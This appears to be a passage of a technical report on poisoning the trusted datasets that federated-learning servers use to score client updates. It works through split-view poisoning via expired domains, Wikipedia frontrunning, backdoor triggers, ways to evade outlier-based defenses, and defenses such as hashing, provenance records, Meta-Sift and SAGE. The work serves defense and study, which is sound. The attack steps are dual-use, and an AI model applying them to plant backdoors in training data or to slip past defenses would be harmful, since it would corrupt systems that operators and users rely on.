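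In the main experiments, nine of 20 clients were malicious. The model classified photographs from CINIC-10, a dataset with ten classes, and reached 80.2 percent accuracy when every client was honest. If the malicious clients agreed on a random label for each image, accuracy fell only to 76.9 percent. If they instead chose the least likely class according to the honest clients' predictions, it fell to 54.6 percent. An attack based on which classes resemble each other reduced it to 45.9 percent.

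Roux and colleagues then added a defense that gradually reduces the weight of clients whose predictions are outliers, and accuracy recovered to at least 77 percent. They also found that malicious clients can evade this defense by copying whichever honest client's prediction does the most harm, so that they never look unusual. On CIFAR-100, this attack reduced accuracy from 66.8 percent to between 46 and 49 percent despite the defense.

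These results don't show that distillation resists poisoned public data. The proof compares what the server learns from all the clients with what it would learn from the honest ones alone, on the same public dataset. If that dataset is poisoned, the honest clients' predictions may not be a safe standard. The experiments measured general accuracy but didn't test for backdoors, and all the clients had similar data.

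The public dataset in these experiments has no labels, however, which should make it much harder to poison. This is an inference that nobody seems to have tested. If an attacker added pictures of dogs containing a trigger to an unlabeled public dataset, honest clients whose models have no backdoor would still mostly recognize dogs, so training on their predictions would teach the server's model to ignore the trigger. The attacker would need another way to supply the false label.

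An attacker could poison the initial model. Even the honest clients' models would then predict the attacker's label, and a defense against outliers might penalize a client that had unlearned the backdoor.

An attacker who controls both the public dataset and some of the clients can add triggered examples for those clients to mislabel, which a clean dataset would lack. Li and colleagues set up something close to this when they tested the ordinary attack by a malicious client. They put correctly labeled triggered examples in the public dataset so that the client's false predictions could reach the other clients. With one malicious client out of five and data spread unevenly among them, the backdoor worked on 74 percent of triggered movie reviews and 42 percent of triggered news items, but it failed on CIFAR-10.

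The limit on malicious clients' influence also depends on what clients send. In 27 of the 51 studies that Freire and colleagues reviewed, clients send logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. Logits have no upper bound, so a single malicious client can again dominate the average unless the server converts them to probabilities before averaging.

Control of the public dataset also creates a privacy risk. *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation* (2025) describes how a server can manipulate the public examples and use a client's predictions on them to infer the mix of labels in the client's private data and whether that data includes a particular record.

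### The same poisoned set used only for scoring

The compromised-generator experiments all involved training on the synthetic set. No experiment has measured what would happen if a server used it only to score updates, though this can be inferred from the earlier calculations.

Suppose 18 percent of the CIFAR-10 set is corrupted, but the initial model is clean and every client is honest. The server might then misjudge some updates and train a worse model, but no backdoor should appear.

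A single malicious client could change this. A corruption share of 18 percent is above all the thresholds estimated earlier for triggered examples. In the first paper's setup, with 15 of 100 clients per round, one malicious client would take part in seven or eight of the 50 rounds. If the server clusters clients by loss, and the losses are the same as in the earlier validation example, each honest model would have an average loss of about 1.49 and the backdoored model 0.27. The low-loss group would contain only the malicious client, so its model would replace the shared one the first time that client took part.

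FLTrust would be harder to control this way because it would still give the 14 honest clients some weight. By the earlier estimate for a root dataset with 20 percent backdoored images, a malicious client would get roughly twice the weight of an honest one. One malicious client in a group of 15 would therefore have about 13 percent of the total weight.

If the server used the poisoned set for both pretraining and scoring, the trust scores could help preserve the backdoor. At first, the triggered root examples would have little effect on the server update, because the model would already give them the attacker's label. Their effect would grow as honest fine-tuning weakened the backdoor. Suppose each example's pull follows the one-parameter model, and the shared model gives the right class a probability of 0.95 on clean examples and the attacker's label a probability of 0.5 on triggered ones.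 In every 100 root examples, the 82 clean ones would have a total pull of 4.1 and the 18 triggered ones a total of 9. The server update would then mostly point toward restoring the backdoor, and the clients whose updates did most to remove it would tend to get the lowest trust scores.

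## Web data that changes after it is listed, and how to check it

Many public image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, so anyone who wants the images has to download them from the original websites. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) explain in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that maintainers avoid distributing the images because of their size and because of copyright and privacy concerns. The five billion images of LAION-5B, one of the largest lists, would take up several hundred terabytes. If a federated server's operator builds a trusted dataset from such a list, the dataset will contain whatever the websites serve on the day of the download, which may differ from what the maintainers saw.

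### Split-view poisoning

Split-view poisoning means changing the content at a listed address after the maintainers indexed it and before someone downloads it. The easiest way is to buy an expired domain name. For example, an attacker could buy a pet shop's expired domain and replace a cat photo that the dataset lists.

1. The maintainers find the photo and add its address to their list with the caption "tabby cat".
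2. The shop closes and stops paying for its domain name, which becomes available to anyone.
3. An attacker looks through the public list for expired domains and buys this one.
4. The attacker's server returns a picture of a dog at the old address.
5. Everyone who downloads the dataset from then on gets a dog with the caption "tabby cat".

The attacker can't edit the caption, because it is stored in the list. If a root dataset takes its labels from captions, the new picture therefore works like a flipped label, and enough of these can reverse trust scores. To support a backdoor, the attacker would buy addresses whose captions name the target class and serve pictures of other things with the trigger added.

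The attacker doesn't need to know when the operator will download the data, because the attacker controls the domain for as long as they pay for it. An attacker could also break into a working website, pressure its owner or alter unencrypted traffic. Carlini and colleagues mention these methods but measured only expired domains.

### What control cost in 2022

Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets, three of celebrity faces labeled by name and seven of images paired with captions. They counted a domain as expired if it failed to resolve from two data centers in both May and August 2022, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. They ranked the buyable domains by the number of listed images per dollar.

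For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, about 40,000 or 70,000 images respectively. The figures for larger budgets differ between versions of the paper. The first version gives 0.02 to 0.79 percent across the ten datasets for $10,000. The current version gives the same range in its text for $1,000, but its table gives 0.01 to 0.61 percent for that amount. The table is probably right, and the range in the text seems to be left over from the first version. Older datasets were generally more exposed because more of their domains had expired.

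New lists were vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, 0.15 percent of its images were on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $10,000. The maintainers had taken nearly a year to collect the images, and some websites had disappeared in the meantime.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged requests to them for six months. They returned an error message instead of images, so they poisoned nothing. They recorded more than 800 downloads, counting one only when a visitor requested at least 90 percent of a dataset's addresses on their domains.

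They also looked for real attacks by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), a set of 3.3 million captioned images, they found one such domain with more than ten images, owned by a speculator who was showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M.

Finally, they simulated an attack on a model trained on LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025 percent of the dataset, for each target. The model gave the chosen picture the attacker's label for 60 percent of the targets. In a second test, an image filter wrongly classed harmless pictures as unsafe for 90 percent of the targets. These models were trained on the whole dataset, but if an operator drew only 100 root examples at random from the same list, the chance of including any of the 1,000 replaced images would be about 1 in 4,000.

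### The same lists today

The maintainers of LAION-5B withdrew it in December 2023, after a researcher found that it contained child sexual abuse material, and released a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B in August 2024. The new list has about 5.5 billion entries, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). The cleaning removed links to illegal images but did not address expired domains.

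Lists of this kind remain popular. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports 2.2 million downloads of DataComp, a related family of datasets, including half a million in October 2024. Some users may have downloaded only the lists and never fetched the images. The addresses come from web crawls between 2014 and 2022, so the oldest are about 12 years old.

Nobody seems to have repeated the count of buyable domains. The closest later figure comes from *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026), which reports trying to download images from 372 million DataComp addresses by April 3, 2026. Of these attempts, 76.1 percent succeeded and 2.9 percent failed because the domain name was unknown. Some of those domains may have failed only temporarily, and others may be expensive or not for sale, so an attacker with $1,000 could probably buy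 far fewer. But the crawl would have counted an expired domain as a success if someone had already bought it and was serving images from it.

A successful download is therefore weak evidence that the content is right. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) examined web pages that a question-answering dataset cited as evidence in 2023. It found that 11.8 percent of the addresses were dead, judging by the status codes that web servers return. The share rose to 16.0 percent when the researchers added addresses that loaded normally but led to an error notice, a substitute page or a placeholder for an unused domain.

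### From a web-scale list to 100 root examples

The calculations here and in the next subsection are original to this report. If an attacker controls a share p of a list and the operator draws n examples uniformly at random, the chance of getting at least one poisoned example is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table applies this to a root dataset of 100 examples, using the shares from the 2022 measurements. The last column is for a validation dataset of 4,000 examples.

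| Share of the list controlled | Chance of at least one poisoned example in 100 | Chance of at least two in 100 | Average number in 4,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 1% | under 0.01% | 0.4 |
| 0.61% | 46% | 12% | 24 |
| 0.79% | 55% | 19% | 32 |

Random selection protects a root dataset well against the $60 attack. Even an attacker who controlled 0.79 percent of the source data would rarely control enough of the root dataset to reverse trust scores. In the one-parameter model from the section on trust scores, if the model gives the right class a probability of 0.95, reversal takes six flipped labels in 100, and the chance of drawing at least six is below 1 in 5,000. But if that probability is 0.99, reversal takes only two flipped labels, and the chance of drawing at least two is 19 percent.

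The number of poisoned examples is more predictable in a larger validation dataset. At 0.61 percent, the attacker would control about 24 of 4,000 images, twice the number that let a backdoored model win under loss-based scoring in the earlier example. But the attacker can use an image for a backdoor only if its caption already names the target class. If the controlled images are spread evenly over ten classes, the attacker could use only two or three of the 24.

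Dead links increase the attacker's share of the downloaded data, because the attacker's addresses all work and some of the others don't. If 76 percent of the honest addresses still respond, as in the DataComp crawl, an attacker with 0.61 percent of the list supplies 0.8 percent of the downloaded images. The increase would be much larger for a very old list. *RefinedGAW* (2026), which describes a dataset of German academic web pages and documents, reports that 75 percent of the web pages from a June 2025 crawl could still be downloaded in August 2026, but only 19 percent of those from February 2013. If only 19 percent of the honest addresses responded, the attacker's share would grow from 0.61 to 3.1 percent.

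The design of some download tools increases the attacker's share in this way. *Theia* (2026) describes how researchers rebuilt part of Incidents1M, a set of disaster photographs distributed as a list of web addresses. They wanted exactly 100,000 images, so whenever an address failed, their tool tried another from the remaining 1.7 million. The tool also checked that each file was complete, to avoid storing partial downloads or error pages saved as images, but a poisoned image can be a complete file and pass this check.

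### Selecting images by keyword

Operators seldom need random images. The operator of a service that recognizes ten kinds of animal, for example, will probably search the captions for those animals' names. The search results can contain a higher share of poisoned images than the full dataset does.

Suppose 200 captions in a list of 400 million contain the name of a rare breed, and an attacker controls 20 of the matching addresses. The attacker controls 0.000005 percent of the list but 10 percent of the entries that name the breed. If half of the other 180 addresses are dead, the attacker's share of the working addresses for that breed is 20 out of 110, or 18 percent.

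If the root dataset has ten classes with ten images each, an attacker who controls 10 percent of the matches for one class gets an average of one poisoned image into the dataset and has about a 66 percent chance of getting in at least one. To control 10 percent of the whole dataset, the attacker would need the same share of the matches for all ten classes, or 200 well-chosen addresses if every class is as rare as this one.

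An attacker can plan such purchases because the captions are public and a service's classes often are too. In the LAION-400M simulation, Carlini and colleagues did this by choosing ten labels that each appeared in the captions of at least 1,000 images on cheap, available domains. The domains needed for all ten labels together cost no more than $1,000. A thousand images may be a small share of the matches for a common word such as "apple", but they could be most of the matches for a rare term. An attacker may also find that no expired domain has any images matching a rare term.

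Websites also tend to cover one subject. A defunct shoe store may have hosted hundreds of pictures of sneakers, so buying a single domain could give an attacker a large share of the images for one brand.

### Frontrunning

Wikipedia publishes complete copies of its text, so everyone who downloads a given copy gets the same data. But anyone can edit most articles, and an edit that is on the page when Wikipedia copies it stays in that copy even if editors undo it minutes later. An attacker can exploit this by making a malicious edit just before Wikipedia copies the article, an attack that Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning.

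The time at which a Wikipedia snapshot will reach a given article is predictable. In 2022, Wikipedia started a snapshot of its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month, and several programs worked through the articles in numerical order. Each snapshot took nearly a day and ran at about the same speed, so if the last one reached an article nine hours after it began, the next one will probably reach it after about nine hours too. Wikipedia also published the start time and progress of each snapshot. In most cases, predictions made this way were within about 30 minutes of the researchers' best estimate of the true time.

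An attacker has to edit a Wikipedia article shortly before the snapshot is taken, so that editors have little time to undo the change. In the researchers' 18-month sample, about 32 percent of corrections took more than an hour. Using cautious assumptions about the timing, they estimated that 6.5 percent of well-timed malicious edits to the English edition would end up in the snapshot. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2 percent. The researchers based these figures on edit logs and made no edits themselves. Wikipedia would probably block an attacker who tried to change thousands of articles, but one who made repeated attempts on a few articles might do better than 6.5 percent.

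A keyboard service that predicts the next word could use Wikipedia sentences as root data. The "label" for a series of words is the word that follows, so a person who edits a sentence controls both the input and the label. Choosing articles at random again helps the operator. By this report's calculation, 1,000 malicious edits would put about 65 poisoned articles in a snapshot of more than six million, and 100 randomly chosen articles would include one of them about 0.1 percent of the time. But if the operator always used the same 100 medical articles, an attacker who knew this could edit all of them and expect six or seven of the edits to end up in the snapshot.

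Carlini and colleagues suggest two defenses for Wikipedia. It could copy the articles in random order, which would prevent attackers from timing their edits. Given that vandalism lasts 2.5 hours on average, they estimate that spreading the copying over 24 hours would protect about 90 percent of articles, assuming the attacker doesn't use other accounts to restore the edit. Wikipedia could also delay each snapshot and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. A delay of one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits that moderators catch from 50 to 90 percent.

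An operator who needs only 100 passages can get much the same benefit without waiting for Wikipedia to change its procedure. They could take the passages from a snapshot, wait a week and keep those still in the live articles. Neither this check nor the official delay would catch an edit that looks correct to human readers.

### Checking a download against its hash

A more complete remedy for split-view poisoning is to check files with a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 code as an existing one. The check has five steps.

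1. When the maintainers first download an image, they compute its hash.
2. They publish the hash in the list, next to the address and caption.
3. The operator downloads the file at that address.
4. The operator computes the hash of the file exactly as it arrived, before resizing or converting it.
5. If the two hashes match, the operator keeps the image. If they differ, the operator discards it.

In the pet shop example, the dog picture would have a different hash from the cat picture, so the operator would discard the dog picture. The attacker could still remove the cat picture from the dataset but could not replace it.

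The maintainers have to compute the hashes from the copies they originally collected. If they download the images again two years later, they may hash an image that an attacker has already swapped in.

*Trainwreck* (2023) recommends SHA-256 or SHA-512 over older hash functions such as MD5, because an attacker may be able to pad a poisoned file until its MD5 hash matches the original's. In practice, this is feasible mainly for an attacker who makes both files. They could prepare a harmless image and a poisoned one with the same MD5 hash, get the harmless one onto the list, and replace it with the poisoned one later.

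### False alarms

A hash changes if a single bit of the file changes. Websites often resize images, crop them or save them in a new format, which causes a hash mismatch even though the picture still shows the same thing.

Carlini and colleagues measured the effect on CC3M, for which they had the original files from 2018. By 2023, 2.9 million of the 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million had the original hash. The other 1.8 million had changed, so strict checking would have discarded more than 60 percent of the images still available. Nearly all of these changes were presumably harmless, since the researchers had searched the same dataset for poisoned domains and found only the one advertiser.

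Documents seem to last somewhat better. In the *RefinedGAW* test, 56 percent of the PDF files that the researchers could still download were identical to the archived copies. But when they extracted the text from those identical files again, it matched the stored text exactly for only 36 percent of them, because the text recognition software's output varied. An operator who hashed the extracted text would get a false alarm for most of the unchanged files.

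COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes, which are designed to stay the same when an image changes slightly and so produce fewer false alarms. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so Carlini and colleagues conclude that these hashes would not meaningfully prevent the attack.

If a list has no hashes, an operator can check each domain's latest registration date and distrust any domain registered after the list was made. This test raises false alarms too. When the researchers compared exact hashes in CC3M, they flagged two more domains that seemed to have new owners. Both still belonged to their original owners, who had let the registrations lapse and had also re-encoded their images.

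False alarms are a much smaller problem for someone choosing 100 images than for someone training on a billion. At the rate measured for CC3M, one in three listed images passes the check, so an operator would need about 300 addresses to get 100 verified images. In the rare-breed example, the check would remove all 20 poisoned images and leave about 60 of the other 180, which is more than enough for a root dataset that needs ten.

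The operator should replace each discarded image with another from the same class. Otherwise, if most images of one class came from a website that later re-encoded its files, strict checking could remove almost all of that class, and FLTrust performs poorly when its root dataset is unbalanced across classes.

### Who uses hashes

Of the ten datasets in the 2022 study, only the face collections PubFig and FaceScrub already had cryptographic hashes of their images. CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B added them after Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers. VGG Face and COYO-700M, which had perceptual hashes, still lacked cryptographic ones.

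A published hash protects only people who check their downloads against it. The researchers looked at the six most popular download scripts for each of the two face datasets, and only one per dataset verified the hashes. They also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

Only some newer datasets include hashes. CommonPool, the largest DataComp list, has a SHA-256 hash for each image, but three other datasets were released without hashes even after the study was public, as Carlini and colleagues complain in a reply to reviewers. They also explain that LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional because many users prefer the larger dataset, which gives a more accurate model, to the safer one.

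### Signed lists and stored copies

Someone who can edit the list can change a caption or replace a hash. The maintainers can guard against this by signing the list with a private key, so that anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that it is the list they signed. The list still needs a hash of each image, because the signature alone can't show whether an image has changed. LAION-5B originally offered a version with a hash for each entry, but the hash covered only the text of the address and caption, so it would still have matched after an attacker replaced the image.

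A signature also can't protect users from a dishonest or compromised maintainer, who could sign one list for most people and a poisoned one for a particular server. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of all published lists, like the logs that record websites' security certificates. An operator could then confirm that everyone else had received the same list.

The simplest protection is to store the data. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes an image dataset whose maintainers store the image files, partly because other people can change the content at a web link. They can do this because they believe the images are in the public domain. When an image has to be removed, they replace it with a similar one from a reserve of about 25 million.

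Operators can't follow this example with most large datasets, but they can with a root dataset. A hundred images take up little space, so an operator can download them once, inspect them and reuse the same copies in every round. Copyright may still be an obstacle. *RefinedGAW* notes that European law is less clear about keeping and sharing a curated collection than about analyzing web data, and the paper releases a list instead of the text.

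A stored copy needs protection from people with access to the server. *Trainwreck* recommends keeping a clean reference copy and regularly comparing its hashes with those of the working copy. Checking 100 files would add almost no time to a training round. The operator should store the reference hashes separately, under another person's control, because an insider who could edit both the images and the hashes could make them match.

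Hashes can also protect examples collected from employees. If each employee signs a hash of their submission, someone other than the person who merges the submissions can check the finished dataset against the signed hashes.

### Official guidance

Government agencies have adopted most of this advice. The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. The guidance recommends that maintainers attach a hash to every listed item, and that users check the hash during download and discard any item that fails. It also advises maintainers to download their own lists periodically and remove or review any item that has changed. For sources such as Wikipedia, it recommends randomized or delayed snapshots.

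The document describes both attacks as realistic even for people with few resources. But its figures for cost and success, including the $60 attack and the 6.5 percent estimate for Wikipedia, come from Carlini and colleagues' study, so they are not new evidence about how vulnerable the lists were in 2025.

Besides checking downloads, it recommends a signed, append-only database that records where data came from and every later change, so that nobody can rewrite the history unnoticed. Whoever makes a change signs it, and a permanently resized or cropped image gets its own entry. Before each training run, the operator verifies the database's certificate. If verification fails, the operator stops the run and audits the whole database.

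For a root dataset, each entry could give the address, the download time, the hash, and the names of the people who assigned and approved the label. If the operator learned in June that an attacker had bought a domain in March, they could find and remove every image downloaded from it since March. They could also use the record to identify the training rounds in which the bad images had affected the scores. Without such a record, they might have to discard the whole dataset.

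The NSA also recommends content credentials, which are signed data attached to a media file that can show who made it, with what tools and how it was edited. It warns that they can't establish whether the content is true. It also suggests asking dataset providers to certify that their data contains no known malicious material, though this certification is only as useful as the provider's checks.

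The guidance is most cautious about raw web crawls, which have no trusted curators to notice a malicious edit and no original, reviewed version from which to compute hashes. It advises organizations that can't examine such data properly not to use it until some infrastructure for establishing trust exists.

### Data that was poisoned before anyone recorded it

Hashes, signatures and stored copies can show that data hasn't changed since someone recorded it, but not that it was clean at the time. If the pet shop's photo had carried a wrong caption from the start, its hash would still match. A Wikipedia snapshot with a frontrunning edit also passes every integrity check, because the poisoned text is what Wikipedia published.

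An attacker may not need to own a website. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examined whether attackers could poison training data by posting public comments. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a recent crawl by Common Crawl, an organization that archives much of the web, and found comment sections on 3.4 percent of them. Text posted there before the crawl would be in the first recorded version of the page.

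With donated data, the attacker can poison an example before submitting it, so a hash computed on arrival would only show whether the false label had changed since then. A record of which account sent each example is more useful, because an operator who discovers that 30 accounts belong to one attacker can remove all 30 contributions. But keeping this record reduces contributors' privacy, as described earlier.

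For public datasets, a matching hash confirms that the operator received the publisher's files. If those files contain a backdoor, the hash still matches. The check still helps somewhat, because researchers who find poison in a public dataset can announce which files are affected, and other users can look for those hashes. Outsiders can't find and report poisoned files in synthetic datasets that are never released.

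Generated data has no earlier original to compare with, and running the generator again usually gives different examples. An operator can hash the output of one run and record the model version, the date and the exact requests. These records would reveal later tampering with the files, but not necessarily the hidden instructions in Li and colleagues' attack. If someone added the instructions after the requests left the server, the server's log would contain only the original requests, and the hashes would match the poisoned images.

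## Finding poisoned examples inside the trusted set

The operator has to inspect the examples themselves to find poison that was in the data from the start. People notice most wrong labels but miss most subtle changes to an image. Software can do better, but it needs thousands of examples, and a typical root dataset has only 100.

### How little poison it takes

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested five defenses that depend on a small clean dataset, first with that dataset clean and then with poison in it. The defenses protect a single model against poisoned training data and don't involve federated learning, so the results don't directly show how FLTrust or Zeno would behave.

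The frequency detector searches training data for poisoned images, and MNTD tests whether a trained model has a backdoor. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU are meant to remove a backdoor from a model. MW-Net trains on partly mislabeled data and gives more weight to examples that improve the model's performance on clean data. In the table, AUC is the chance that MNTD gives a backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a clean one.

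| Defense | Measure (%) | Poisoned examples | Clean dataset | Poisoned dataset | Guessing or no defense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency detector | Poisoned images caught | 1 in 100 | 99.95 | 3.11 | 50 |
| MNTD | AUC | 10 in 1,000 | 99.92 | 62.78 | 50 |
| Neural Cleanse | Backdoor success afterwards | 30 in 1,000 | 18.83 | 62.67 | 97.4 |
| I-BAU | Backdoor success afterwards | 8 in 1,000 | 12.58 | 81.82 | 97.4 |
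| MW-Net | Accuracy of the trained model | 20 in 100 | 91.18 | 81.84 | 69.99 |

A single poisoned image made the frequency detector much worse than guessing, presumably because the detector learned to treat the trigger as a sign of a clean image. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU both add a trigger to some of the clean images and retrain the model to ignore it. I-BAU uses fewer images for this, and Zeng and colleagues think that is why less poison overwhelms it.

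In the paper's table, only I-BAU deteriorates dramatically with less than 1 percent poison, although the summary says this of these defenses generally. MW-Net held up best. With a fifth of its trusted labels wrong, it produced a model 12 points more accurate than one trained with no defense. It is also the closest of the five to validation scoring, since it weights training examples by how much they improve the model's performance on trusted ones. However, the wrong labels were apparently random, and an attacker could choose more harmful ones.

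Later work outside federated learning found both more and less sensitivity to poisoned examples. *GARD* (2026) describes a way to remove backdoors from a model that matches images with text, using 20,000 trusted images, 20 from each of 1,000 classes. Adding one image with the backdoor trigger and the attacker's label raised the backdoor's success rate from 0.8 to 19 percent, and adding two raised it to 69 percent. Two images are 0.01 percent of the dataset but 9 percent of the images with that label. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed near 60 percent, so checking it would not have revealed the backdoor.

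*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports a more gradual decline in a detector that compares new inputs with trusted examples. When 5 percent of those examples contained the same trigger as the attack, the detector's AUC fell from 98 to 93 percent. The AUCs of two other versions fell from 100 to 88 percent and from 97 to 91 percent. The effect of poison therefore depends on how a defense uses its trusted data. *GARD* trains on that data, so it is more like a server that pretrains on a proxy dataset than one that only scores updates.

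### What inspectors notice

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether people can find poisoned images. They made 16 datasets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images each and poisoned 100 images in each dataset, using a different attack for each. They recruited 48 inspectors from three data-labeling companies. Three inspectors checked each dataset, and each inspector saw only one. The inspectors looked at every image with its label and judged whether the image was clean and matched the label.

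They wrongly rejected 9 percent of the clean images. The table shows how much poison they missed. Its last two columns are this report's calculations for an operator with the same error rates who checks 100 examples, ten of them poisoned.

| What the attack changes | Attacks tested | Poisoned images missed | Corruption share after checking | Chance that some poison remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
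| Label only | 1 | 8% | 1.0% | 58% |
| Label and image | 10 | 11% | 1.3% | 68% |
| Image only | 5 | over 86% | 9.5% | nearly 100% |

When an attack changed only the image, the inspectors did little better than rejecting a random tenth of the dataset, which would miss 90 percent of the poison. These attacks are hard to spot because the images still match their labels and the changes may be faint patterns spread over the whole picture.

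Zeng and colleagues note that they used only CIFAR-10, whose images are just 32 pixels wide and hard to make out. Inspectors might do better with larger images, especially if the trigger is a visible object.

These results weaken the argument that a root dataset is safe because it is small enough to check by hand. A small dataset is less work to check, but inspectors are no more accurate, and each example they miss is a larger share of the total. Checking is still worthwhile because, in the calculation, it reduced wrong labels from 10 percent to about 1 percent, well below the 5 percent that reverses trust scores in the one-parameter model at q = 0.95. For triggered examples with wrong labels, the remaining 1.3 percent is below the estimated threshold for direction-based scoring but just above the threshold for accuracy-based scoring.

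A second inspector would help catch wrong labels. If the two made mistakes independently, they would both miss only about 1 percent of the triggered images with wrong labels, but together they would also reject 17 percent of the clean ones. In practice, they would probably find the same images difficult, and so both miss more than 1 percent.

Having employees generate the examples, as Cao and colleagues propose, is a better safeguard than inspection. If an honest employee photographs a dog, no outsider has had a chance to alter the picture, so nobody needs to check it for a faint pattern.

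Poison that inspectors can't see may also do less harm when the server uses the data to score models than when it trains on it, though nobody seems to have tested this. For example, a validation image might show a dog with a hidden trigger and have the correct label, "dog". A clean model and a backdoored one would both classify it as a dog, so neither would get a higher score from it. But training on such images can plant a backdoor. Zeng and colleagues cite an attack that does so by poisoning only 0.05 percent of a training dataset.

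But an attacker could alter the dog picture so that ordinary models mistake it for a cat while people still see a dog. The image would then count against honest updates much as a flipped label does, and an inspector would approve it.

### Splitting the data against itself

Zeng and colleagues tested five existing methods that rank examples by how suspicious they look, and kept the 100 least suspicious images in each CIFAR-10 class. Each method did worse than random selection against some attacks. In one test, an attacker had poisoned 10 percent of the dog images, and all 100 dog images that one method kept were poisoned. That method looked for images close to a typical example that it had reconstructed from a model trained on the same data. The model had probably learned the trigger as the most typical feature of a dog.

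A model tends to learn backdoored images quickly, so a filter can rank examples by loss early in training and remove those with unusually low losses. But mislabeled images have high losses, so the filter kept 4.5 times as many of them as random selection would have.

Their own method, Meta-Sift, looks for a conflict between two parts of the data. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures of cats and dogs have the wrong label. A model trained on the 900 correct pictures will get nearly all of the other 100 "wrong", so its loss on them will be very high. Any other split of the same sizes puts some mislabeled pictures in the training part and some correct ones in the test part, which usually lowers the test loss. Meta-Sift therefore searches for the training part B that makes the loss on the remaining data as large as possible:

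maximize Σ L(θ(B), zᵢ) over the examples zᵢ outside B,

where θ(B) is the model trained on B and L is its loss. B has to contain the same number of examples from each class and at least half of the data overall. Trying every possible split would take far too long, so Meta-Sift gives each example a weight vᵢ between 0 and 1 instead of placing it wholly in one part. The model trains to reduce Σ vᵢLᵢ, while the weights change to increase Σ (1 − vᵢ)Lᵢ. The procedure has five steps.

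1. Train a model on all the data for one pass, with every weight set to 1.
2. Make a second pass in small batches. For each batch, take a trial training step, adjust the weights according to the resulting losses, and then take the real step with the new weights. A small neural network calculates each example's weight from its loss, so the method doesn't have to adjust thousands of weights separately.
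3. Repeat the first two steps with different random seeds. The main tests used five runs.
4. Randomly crop, rotate, flip and blur every image, get its weight from each run, and average the results. A clean image should keep a high weight despite these changes.
5. Keep the images with the highest average weight in each class.

(The paper's formula for adjusting the weights lowers the second sum instead of raising it. This looks like a sign error, so anyone reimplementing the method should check it against the released code.)

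Repeating the selection and randomly altering the images both greatly increase the number of images that can be selected before a poisoned one is included. In one test on CIFAR-10, the limit was 1,550 images with a single run and 5,170 with five. Without the random alterations, it was 280.

Zeng and colleagues tested Meta-Sift on small photographs, traffic signs, celebrity faces and parts of ImageNet, a large photo collection. They used up to 12 attacks on each, including random and targeted label flipping, backdoors with wrong labels, and subtle changes to correctly labeled images. In every test, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images, and none were poisoned. The selected images also worked as trusted data. A backdoor succeeded 11 percent of the time when I-BAU used 1,000 selected traffic signs, 13 percent when it used clean images, and 97 percent when it used a random sample of the poisoned dataset.

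The method can confidently identify only about 5 percent of a dataset as clean, though for some attacks the share is much higher. It also needs most examples to be clean. It still worked on CIFAR-10 with 40 percent poison, but at 50 percent, about 12 to 32 percent of the images it selected in the affected classes were poisoned.

Zeng and colleagues suspect that Meta-Sift favors images that are especially consistent with their class. In federated learning, a root dataset of such images could leave out unusual but genuine cases, and honest clients whose data consists of those cases might get lower trust scores.

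### Learning from known poison

Someone verifying that some examples are clean will occasionally confirm that others are poisoned. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of verified example. Its main tests on CIFAR-10 started with 20 verified clean images, two from each class, and two verified poisoned ones.

Training a classifier on 22 images would fail because it would simply memorize them. SAGE instead uses a network trained on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, to convert each image into a list of features. It measures the cosine similarity sᵢⱼ between each unverified image i and each verified image j, then estimates the probability that image i is poisoned:

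ĝᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τsᵢⱼ) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τsᵢⱼ)

gⱼ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, and τ controls how much extra weight the closest matches get. SAGE removes any image whose estimate is at least 0.5. When τ is 13, one of the values in the paper, it removes an image if its similarity to the two poisoned examples exceeds its similarity to the 20 clean ones by about 0.18.

The researchers tested attacks that subtly alter images but leave their labels correct. Inspectors mostly miss these attacks. Three of them try to make a model misclassify one particular test image. When 500 of 50,000 images were poisoned, SAGE found at least 480 of them on average. It removed fewer than 1,000 images in total, up to half of which were clean. The attacks succeeded in up to 100 percent of trials without a defense and in at most 5 percent with SAGE.

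By this report's calculation, a root dataset of 100 images drawn at random from the original pool would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one poisoned image. After SAGE's filtering, the chance would be 4 percent or less.

SAGE was less effective against backdoors. It reduced their success rates from around 90 percent to between 13 and 46 percent, so many poisoned examples probably remained. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found only about half of the poisoned images.

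An operator also has to find the first two poisoned examples. If 1 percent of the pool is poisoned, even an expert who never made a mistake would have to examine about 200 images on average to find two. A provenance record could make these examples much easier to find if the operator learns that an attacker took over a website listed in it.

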